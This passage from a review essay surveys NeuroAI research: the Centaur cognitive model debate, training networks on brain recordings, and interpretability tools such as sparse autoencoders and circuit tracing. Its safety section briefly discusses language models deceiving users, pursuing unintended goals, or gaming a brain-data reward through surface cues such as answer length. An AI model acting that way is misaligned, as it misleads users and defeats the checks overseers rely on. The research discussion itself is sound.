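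Convergence may also be a poor guide to any particular AI system. In Mahner and colleagues' analysis, the dimensions specific to a model accounted for as much of its similarity structure as the universal ones. A brain score mostly reflects the universal part, so it is weak evidence about the rest. Chen and Bonner add that universality always depends on which networks the researchers compare. For example, if every network in a set were trained to count red pixels, red-pixel counting would be universal in that set.

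### The dispute over Centaur

Centaur predicts both people's choices and their brain activity, so it might seem a stronger case. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, made it by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's open language model. The training data were written records of 160 psychology experiments, containing more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. They kept the original weights fixed and trained only new ones, which added 0.15% to the total.

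For people whose data were not used to train it, Centaur's average negative log-likelihood was 0.44 (lower is better), compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for cognitive models designed for each type of experiment. This means Centaur assigned an average probability of about 64% (a geometric mean) to the choice a person made, while Llama assigned 56% and the cognitive models 57%.

Binz and colleagues then tested whether Centaur's activations could predict fMRI responses, although its training included no brain data. One dataset came from 94 people doing the two-step task. In a common version, the player picks one of two spaceships, each of which usually flies to a particular planet but sometimes to the other one. The player then makes a second choice, which may yield treasure. Centaur predicted brain activity better than Llama did at every layer tested. In the other dataset,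 five people read 1,000 short sentences. Averaged over layers, Centaur's correlation was 0.007 higher than Llama's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0002 to 0.013, and the difference was not significant at any single layer. This analysis shows that fine-tuning did not damage Llama's fit to language areas, which is mainly what Binz and colleagues included it to check.

The comparison with Llama is a good control because the two models have the same architecture and nearly all the same weights, so the improvement on the two-step task must come from the fine-tuning. But fine-tuning trains a model to track whatever helps predict the next choice, including whether the last choice was rewarded and whether the player tends to repeat choices. Brain activity also varies with rewards and choices. Centaur could predict brain activity better by tracking these quantities more closely, even if it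 turned them into decisions differently from people.

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, call inferring a similar mechanism from similar output the "ascription fallacy". They gave other language models, without fine-tuning, a description of the two-step task's reward structure, and report that these models matched people's choices about as well as Centaur did. The comparison is approximate because they estimated the choice probabilities by sampling answers, whereas Binz and colleagues read them directly from the model. They also obtained high correlations with fMRI responses without using the models' internal activity. This shows that a high correlation with brain regions can arise without any match to a model's internal representations, but it was not a replication and doesn't explain why Centaur did better than Llama.

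Da Pelo and colleagues also point out that Centaur's weights don't change during a task, whereas people learn from each reward. But a language model's activity can change as it reads the record of earlier rewards, which might amount to a similar learning rule, so the objection is weaker than it looks. Memory is a clearer difference, because people can hold about three or four items in working memory, while Centaur can look back over thousands of words. The difference also affects its behaviour. O'Grady (2025) describes criticism that Centaur recalls far too many digits and produces superhuman reaction times. University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* attributes similar findings to tests by Bowers and colleagues.

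#### Shortcuts

Other critics argue that Centaur may not be doing the tasks at all. After *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* raised this possibility, *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) tested Centaur on the four tasks where it had done best. The researchers deleted the instructions but kept the description of what participants did in one condition, and replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time in another. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the cognitive models did on all four tasks. When the researchers deleted everything except the sequence of choices, Centaur still outperformed the cognitive models on two of the four.

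The test with the false instruction is weaker evidence against Centaur than it seems. Centaur is meant to predict what participants did, and the rest of the text showed that they had not answered "J" every time. A person asked to predict the next choice would also be right to ignore the instruction. The test with only the choices is stronger evidence, because it shows that patterns such as repetition or alternation can be enough to predict choices better than a theory of the task does. Centaur still predicted significantly better with the original text in every comparison, so it doesn't rely on these patterns alone.

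A model that relies on a person's earlier choices may also do worse when it has to generate those choices itself. In the usual test, Centaur predicts each choice after reading the person's real choices up to that point, so its own mistakes don't accumulate. Musslick (2025) reports that Centaur predicts choices well but generates behaviour that diverges from human data. Binz and colleagues had run Centaur on its own in only three of 160 experiments, and found behaviour broadly like people's. In one, it earned an average of 54.1 points against 52.8 for people, though a model can match people's average score without matching their sequence of choices.

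#### What Centaur's makers claim

In *Not Even Wrong*, Pirolli (2025) notes that Binz and colleagues originally presented Centaur as the first true unified model of human cognition, then moderated this claim in the published paper. The published paper describes turning the model into a unified theory as the next step. This partly answers the objection in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that successful prediction is not successful explanation. But Binz and colleagues still describe the model's internal representations as more aligned with human brain activity, which readers can easily take as a claim about mechanism.

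Binz and colleagues also show how a model that isn't a theory can help produce one. People in an earlier experiment had chosen between two products using ratings from four experts of differing reliability. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, suggested that people count the positive ratings and use the best expert to break ties. The researchers then looked for choices that Centaur predicted but this rule missed. In those cases, people had sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. A revised rule, a weighted average of the two strategies, fitted the data as well as Centaur did, and people can understand it.

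*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) extends this approach by using Centaur's simulated choices in an automated search for theories. The resulting theories predicted new human data better than the standard theories it started from. The search could succeed without Centaur working like a person, because the simulated choices only had to resemble human ones in the respects that distinguished the competing theories. The paper acknowledges that the search could have produced theories of Centaur rather than of people, and that only human data could reveal this. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) also recommends continually checking any such simulator against human data.

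### Brain fit and robustness

A network's fit to the brain could help predict how the network will behave, even if it doesn't reveal the network's algorithm. Vision researchers have mostly tested this with adversarial images, which cause errors in networks but look normal to people.

In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs* (2020), Dapello, Marques and colleagues first found that networks whose activity better matched macaque V1 were harder to fool. They then deliberately changed the match by replacing the first stage of several networks with a fixed simulation of V1, including its random variability. On a combined test of adversarial images and ordinary corruptions such as blur, the new networks outperformed the originals by 18% and the best existing methods by 3%. The 3% is more useful to anyone deciding whether to use brain data, because it suggests that most of the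 improvement was available without neuroscience.

Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2023) later trained networks on IT recordings from macaques while preserving their accuracy at recognising objects. They tested the match to IT on macaques whose recordings were not used in training. The more a network resembled IT, the more closely its mistakes resembled people's and the better it resisted adversarial images. The improvements carried over to pictures in a different style but not to kinds of object missing from the neural training data, which is a serious limit because robustness matters most in unforeseen situations.

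These experiments show that training a network towards the brain can make it more robust, but a network with a good regression score isn't necessarily robust. Only one of Jagadeesh and colleagues' two versions of ResNet-50 was trained to resist adversarial images, but the two had nearly equal IT scores.

Human judgments may provide some of the same benefits as brain recordings more cheaply. Mahner and colleagues examined nine vision models that another team had trained further to match people's judgments of which objects are similar. Eight of them became more universal, and the models' predictions of both IT activity and human choices improved. Linsley and colleagues' neural harmonizer also used information from people instead of recordings, and it produced networks that predicted IT better. A fair test of brain data would therefore compare it with human judgments that cost the same to collect.

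Brain-tuning means training a language or speech model on brain recordings. Toneva writes in The Transmitter that brain-tuned models predict responses from new people listening to new stories, using features beyond word length. Donoso (2026), in *Human brain data*, cites a study in which recordings from as few as eight people improved auditory models on tasks that depend on meaning. To show that the brain data caused such improvements, researchers need to train a second copy of the model on the same stories with the recordings shuffled. The second copy would get the same extra training, but without useful information from the brain.

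### Could brain data make AI safer?

In *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), Mineault and colleagues propose using neuroscience to make AI systems safer, in part by training them on brain data. They argue that people are a useful model because they cope well with unfamiliar situations, explore without too much danger and cooperate. If these abilities depend on how the brain represents the world, a network that learned similar representations might acquire some of the same abilities.

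Donoso, who works for the company Ouroboros Neurotechnologies, makes the more specific proposal of adding brain recordings to the human ratings that AI companies already use to train language models. A rating shows only which answer someone preferred, but brain recordings might also show how confident or conflicted the person was. Donoso suggests starting with electroencephalography (EEG), which uses electrodes on the scalp and costs much less than fMRI. Donoso acknowledges that no company's standard training process includes such data yet. The obvious control, which would cost almost nothing, is to ask raters how confident they are.

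The supply of data is another difficulty. Donoso estimates that two public platforms hold roughly 300 terabytes of brain recordings, compared with about 2,000 terabytes of text on the indexed web, but he warns that the two aren't directly comparable byte for byte. A two-second fMRI scan can produce 100,000 numbers while the listener hears perhaps five words. Such recordings cover few situations for their size, and Dapello, Kar and colleagues' results suggest that the range of situations covered matters.

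The evidence that fitting the brain makes AI systems safer also comes mostly from perception. Resistance to altered photographs is useful in a self-driving car, but it is little evidence of whether a language model will deceive its users or pursue a goal its developers didn't intend. Resembling a brain doesn't guarantee good conduct either, since people deceive one another. Brain signals of reward or value would show what a rater wants, which may differ from what is good for others.

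Training on brain data also makes the brain score less useful as a check. Once developers reward a model for predicting recordings, it can improve its score by using anything that correlates with brain activity, just as text models use letter counts to predict responses in auditory cortex. A model might learn to predict a rater's discomfort from the length or topic of an answer without learning what made the answer objectionable. To detect this, developers would have to test the model on answers where length and topic are misleading, and judge it by its behavior.

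## Predictive surrogates of AI systems in interpretability research

Developers can also check a language model by looking inside it, with the same full access that makes networks attractive as stand-ins for brain areas. Yet researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out how trained networks compute, often study a second network they have trained to imitate the first. This surrogate is much like the digital twin of a brain area, and its makers also judge it partly by how well it predicts.

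Interpretability researchers use surrogates because a model's own units are hard to interpret. One unit may respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a layer represents more features than it has units, and stores each feature as a direction across many units.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is meant to find those directions. Researchers first run the language model on a large amount of text and record the activations *x* at one layer. The autoencoder then converts each *x* into a much longer list of numbers *z*, most of them zero, and tries to rebuild *x* from that list:

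$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

Here *f* is a function such as ReLU that sets many values to zero. In the standard version, training minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1 ,$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error, and the second charges for the total size of the numbers in *z*. Each column of *W*_dec is a direction in the layer, and researchers treat these directions as the model's features. In Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues' *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, an autoencoder had 73,728 features for a layer of 2,304 numbers.

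This objective doesn't involve meaning, so researchers label the features afterwards, usually by showing a language model the passages in which a feature is most active. They score the label by how well it predicts where else the feature is active. Even if both the reconstructions and the labels score well, the autoencoder may not have found the concepts the model computes with. A label can score well by describing something that merely occurs alongside whatever activates the feature, as Šekrst and Geld (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*.

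### Random networks and known features

Untrained networks are as useful a baseline here as they are for brain scores. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on models with up to 7 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models, and on copies of these models with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, then used each description to judge whether the words that activate the feature had been marked correctly.

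In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. A random network has learned nothing about language, but it still turns a given word into a fairly consistent pattern of activity. A feature can therefore respond to that one word and receive an accurate label. When the researchers gave each word a new random input every time it appeared, the scores fell almost to chance.

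Heap and colleagues found that in the later layers of trained models, features responded to a wider range of words, as more abstract features should, while features of random networks mostly stayed tied to one or a few words. The usual scores don't capture this difference, though in smaller models the random copies did score noticeably worse. Heap and colleagues don't conclude that autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

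Korznikov and colleagues instead randomised the autoencoder. In one version they froze the decoder's directions at random values, and in another they froze the encoder. In a "soft-frozen" version, each direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. They report these scores:

| Test | Fully trained | With random parts |
|---|---|---|
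| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of feature labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding a given concept with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The soft-frozen version is a weaker control than it sounds, because its directions can still learn a good deal. Two random directions in a 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, but a direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point can still reach about 0.6 with almost any target (√(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6). The near-tie does show, however, that getting the directions exactly right barely improves scores on these tests.

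Korznikov and colleagues provide more direct evidence from a test in which the true features were known. They built artificial activations by adding up, on average, 20 of 3,200 features in a 100-dimensional space. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones. There are more than 10⁵¹ ways to choose 20 features from 3,200, so many wrong combinations can add up to roughly the right activation.

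The fourth design, which always keeps a fixed number of features active, recovered 99.9% of the features when all were equally common. So recovery is possible in principle, but it depends on the design and the data, and the reconstruction score doesn't show whether it has happened.

### From autoencoders to replacement models

An autoencoder describes a layer's state but not how the model computes the next one. A transcoder is a similar network that predicts an MLP's output from its input, where the MLP is the block of nonlinear units in each layer of a transformer. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares the two on a transformer whose features are known. The transcoder's output directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 with the true ones, against 0.47 for the autoencoder. Predicting the MLP's output thus recovered the features better than reconstructing a layer's state, but a similarity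 of 0.71 still means that a typical direction was about 45 degrees off.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic used transcoders to build a surrogate of a whole language model. They applied their four-step method to a small 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model of the time.

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder. Its features at layer ℓ read the model's running list of numbers *x*, the residual stream, and help to predict the output *y* of the MLP at that layer and every later one:

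$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell'\to\ell}_{\text{dec}}\,a^{\ell'} .$$

JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training minimises the error in *ŷ* plus a charge for active features.

2. Put the transcoder in place of all the MLPs and keep the original attention heads, which move information between words. The result is the replacement model.

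3. For one chosen prompt, hold the attention patterns fixed and add the transcoder's errors back in as constants. This produces a "local" replacement model.

4. Draw an attribution graph, in which each arrow shows how much one feature contributes to another (its activation times the weight between them). Then prune the graph to the parts that most affect the output.

The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, about 88 of them active per word, and a reconstruction error of 11.5%. For Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million features had an error of 21.7%. The replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next word as the original on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were harder to match than average, because the researchers included only those that the original got right with less than 80% confidence.

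Scores on other prompts can be much higher. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports a replacement model that matched the original 98.7% of the time, and concludes that poor decomposition can't explain why a certain circuit was missing. That conclusion is too strong, because two networks can predict the same next word using different features.

The local replacement model matches the original model's output exactly on its chosen prompt, but only because the researchers added back the transcoder's errors. The match is therefore not evidence that the two models share a mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues recognise this, and test their attribution graphs by intervening on the original model.

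### Testing the graphs on the original model

Their clearest example is how Haiku adds 36 and 59. The graph showed two pathways, one for the last digit and one for the rough size of the sum. Suppressing the feature for a first number ending in 6 disrupted the last-digit pathway but left the other mostly intact. The model then answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 + 9 instead of 6 + 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the feature for the 9 should have produced 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly showed which parts depended on which, but it wasn't precise enough to predict both answers.

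In broader tests on the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in turn on 20 prompts and measured the effect on later features. The influence shown in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. They ignored whether an effect was positive or negative, so the correlation doesn't show that the graphs distinguish excitation from inhibition.

Some of the agreement may also be built in. With attention fixed, removing a feature changes the features that read from it directly by almost exactly the amount in the graph, since both follow from the same weights. The informative test is whether the graph also predicts the indirect effects. In the case studies, the researchers often had to set features to negative multiples of their normal values, not just to zero, to change the output. They typically also tried several layers and used the one with the largest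 effect. Like choosing the network layer that best predicts V4, this search makes success more likely.

In another test, the researchers applied the same perturbation to the local replacement model and the original, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew quickly over further layers. Larger transcoders, which predicted the original's outputs better, were slightly less faithful in this test. A surrogate that predicts outputs better can therefore be less accurate about the effects of interventions.

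The design of the transcoder can also hide a mechanism. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, and Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced one another. The cross-layer transcoder merged the chain into features in the first layer, which made the graph simpler but removed the reinforcement. If the original model works by reinforcement, the simpler graph misrepresents its mechanism.

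Other failures are easier to see. Because the method fixes the attention patterns, it can't explain why the model attends to one word rather than another. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter beside the right option, but didn't show how the model knew that 1945 was right. In the part of a graph for a malware request disguised with scrambled spelling, nearly everything was unexplained error. Such a prompt is unlike most of the text used to train the transcoder, and is one a safety researcher would particularly want to understand. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which announced free software for tracing circuits in open models, describes the graphs as only partially revealing the model's steps.

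### Matching outputs without matching sensitivities

Even a transcoder with no error on its training data could have learned a different function from the MLP it replaces, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose an MLP's output equals its first input, and its first and second inputs are always equal in ordinary text. A transcoder that copies the second input makes no errors on ordinary text. But if an experimenter changes only the first input, the MLP's output will change and the transcoder's won't.

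The Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly, would expose the error. Its entries for the first and second inputs are (1, 0) in the MLP and (0, 1) in the transcoder, so their cosine similarity is zero. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a proposal to penalise such differences during training. The penalty would help for small changes near the training data, but a surrogate could still be wrong further away.

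*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measures how well the Jacobians of six transcoders for Google's open Gemma 3 models agree with those of the MLPs they approximate. In the late layers, the transcoders scored 0.1 to 0.2 lower than a simpler method that keeps only some of the MLP's own units. Many transcoder features were near-copies of MLP units, and these copies accounted for almost all the agreement. The other features, which are the main reason to train a transcoder, contributed little in most layers.

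Some researchers therefore split up the model's own weights instead of training a network to imitate it. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) reports that one such method gave a better balance of accuracy and simplicity than transcoders. As a check, it also proposes comparing the results of replacing one layer at a time, replacing all the layers and giving each the original model's activity, and replacing all the layers and giving each the activity produced by the earlier replacements. If every replacement performs the original computation, all three results should be similar.

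### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Serre and Pavlick's example of a network that predicted planetary orbits comes from Keyon Vafa and colleagues, who trained a transformer on tens of millions of simulated orbits. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), they tested whether its accurate predictions relied on Newton's law of gravitation,

$$F = \frac{G\,m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

which gives the force between two masses at a distance *r*.

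The researchers tested the transformer with an inductive bias probe, which examines how a network extrapolates from a few examples. They trained it a little further on a small dataset that gave the force at each point of an orbit. A network already organised around Newton's law should extend these examples correctly. But when the researchers searched for the equation that best fitted the transformer's predicted forces, they found a nonsensical law. According to The Transmitter, the law also changed depending on which part of the data they examined.

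A planet's path around a star is close to an ellipse, and a network can continue an ellipse from earlier points without calculating any force. The probe shows what the transformer learns easily, so it can't rule out that the transformer contains information about force. But if the transformer had calculated each position from the force, it should have learned easily to output the force.

### Many circuits for one network

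Vafa and colleagues knew the law behind their data. Interpretability researchers know the network's weights, and Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether that is enough to find a network's one true mechanism. They used networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

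They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that compute XOR correctly when everything else is removed, and found 85. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's units as logic gates, and found about 536 per circuit on average, or 45,543 in all.

One unit can have several readings, each consistent with everything the unit does. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one input is 1, and 2 when both are. The unit computes OR if any activation above 0.5 counts as "on", but AND if the cut-off is 1.5.

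Starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network did not single out one explanation. A search for two XOR algorithms found 159 ways to locate one or the other in the network, all of which passed the intervention tests perfectly. Across many networks, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five.

Some of this variety may be real, because a network that computes the same thing twice has two circuits to find. XOR is also a very easy task, so a supporter of contravariance would expect it to put few constraints on the circuits. Consistent with that, networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, up to about four gates. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s still had at least 3,209 valid circuits in its last layers alone.

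Méloux and colleagues consider whether an explanation of a model needs to be unique. Someone who only wants to predict or control the model can use any explanation that works. The choice matters to someone who wants to know what the model would do after an untested change, because rival circuits can give different predictions. Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the simplest circuit would resolve this, since one extra unit is a poor reason to reject a circuit.

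The instability also affects language models. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites evidence that a standard search method can find a markedly different circuit when researchers paraphrase the prompts. One response is to test a weaker claim. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) gives a statistical procedure for certifying that at least one set of no more than *k* components performs above a chosen threshold. The number of tests needed grows with the inverse square of the best set's margin over the threshold, so halving the margin takes about four times as many tests. In a recurrent network whose candidate sets performed exactly at the threshold, the procedure wrongly certified the claim in 1.4% of 50,000 trials, within the 5% allowed. A certificate shows that a small circuit is enough to exceed the threshold, but another circuit might perform just as well.

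### When the mapping does the work

Some of Méloux and colleagues' tests come from causal abstraction, the theory of when a simple algorithm describes a network. The main test is an interchange intervention. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it starts by adding the first two and stores their sum in a particular part of a layer. Researchers run the network on 1, 2, 3 and then on 4, 5, 6. They then copy that part's activity from the second run, where the stored sum should be 9, into the first run. If the hypothesis is right, the network should now answer 9 + 3 = 12. The score is the share of such swaps in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

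The stored sum may be spread over many units, so researchers first re-encode the layer's activity with an alignment map, make the swap, and convert the result back. The map is usually linear. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if any reversible map is allowed, every network matches every algorithm under fairly weak conditions. These conditions include that different inputs produce different activity in the layer, and that each possible output results from some pattern of activity there. A flexible enough map can then recover the input from the activity, run the algorithm itself, and insert whatever activity produces the required output.

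They also found this in practice. One task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. With nonlinear maps, language models with random weights scored 100% on the interchange test, as did the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do the task. Neuroscientists restrict brain mappings to weighted sums for much the same reason.

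Linear maps avoid the problem, so the proof doesn't undermine the many studies that use them. But those studies depend on the assumption that the network stores information linearly, and there is good evidence that it doesn't always do so. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow. They found that simpler maps were enough as training progressed, so the complexity a map needs may be evidence of what a network has learned.

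### What full access adds

Despite these problems, interpretability researchers can form a hypothesis with a surrogate and test it on the original at any point in the computation, which neuroscientists can rarely do. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and it answered "Austin". The attribution graph contained features for Texas. When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

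Šekrst and Geld, who otherwise liken replacement models to the model organisms of biology, accept this as the best standard available. The features come from the surrogate but their effects are measured in the original model, so a surrogate that misrepresented the computation would tend to predict effects that failed to appear. This is a good reason to trust a tested claim from a replacement model more than an untested one from a digital twin, though the test supports only the claim tested.

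Testing takes a lot of work for each prompt, so researchers want explanations that take less work. Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in 2026, use two modified copies of a language model. One describes an activation in English, and the other reconstructs the activation from that description. For three Claude models, including Claude Opus 4.6, the reconstructions captured about 60–80% of the variance.

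Šekrst and Geld object that this score shows only that the description *identifies* the activation. A barcode, for example, identifies a book without describing it. Training starts from readable summaries and penalises drift from that style, which keeps the descriptions in fluent English but doesn't make them true.

The descriptions have still been useful. They suggested that early versions of Opus 4.6 were treating an English speaker as Russian, which led researchers to faulty training data. According to another description, a model expected a reward for even numbers. Researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised", rebuilt the activation from the edited description, and added the difference to the model, which changed its choices. The method's developers took this as evidence that the model held a belief before choosing. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edit might have worked like a new instruction,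 so the experiment shows that the altered state affects the choice but not what kind of state it is.

### Why intervention is not enough

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe this gap between affecting an output and having a known function, along with several others, in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. They draw on cases in which neuroscientists had to learn the same lessons.

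The first gap is between the information a system represents and the information it uses. Researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. Language models also encode grammatical properties that their task doesn't require. To show that a model uses some information, researchers need to remove or change it and see whether later stages respond as expected, as they did in the Dallas experiment.

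A component can affect behaviour without having the function that the effect suggests. Briefly silencing one song area in a zebra finch disrupts its singing, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same area. The sudden silencing had also disturbed circuits downstream. Removing an attention head from a language model can lead to the opposite error, because later parts of the model sometimes compensate and make the head look less important than it was.

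Hu and colleagues recommend stating what a component is supposed to do and testing predictions that would fail if it did something else. For example, the Texas features might represent the state, or they might only make "Austin" more likely. Swapping them for California's should also change the model's answer about the state flower from the bluebonnet to the poppy in the first case, but not in the second.

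Knowing what each part does doesn't show how the parts depend on one another. When a mouse prepares a movement, neural activity in both halves of its premotor cortex predicts what it will do. Each half might keep the plan by itself or need the other. When experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity recovered soon afterwards. When they silenced both, the activity didn't recover before the mouse had to move. It took both experiments to show that either half can hold the plan and restore it in the other.

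Ameisen and colleagues' addition experiments provide some evidence of this kind. The last-digit pathway still worked when they suppressed the rough-size features, so the two pathways work largely in parallel. This evidence about organisation comes from the original model, but it is coarse because the researchers suppressed whole groups of features and held attention fixed.

Hu and colleagues also suggest looking for what stays the same across training runs, tasks and models. Autoencoders trained from different random starts often disagree about individual features but agree about the broader subspaces those features occupy. Similarly, circuits in language models of different sizes can follow much the same algorithm with different components. This partly answers Méloux and colleagues, since researchers who can't tell which of many circuits is the real one may still establish what the circuits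 have in common.

Neuroscientists have begun to use these methods on their own surrogates. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) fits a sparse autoencoder to a transformer trained on neural recordings, which makes the autoencoder a surrogate of a surrogate. Researchers can test what a feature does in the transformer and whether it affects the predictions, but they need experiments on the animal to find out whether its brain uses anything similar.
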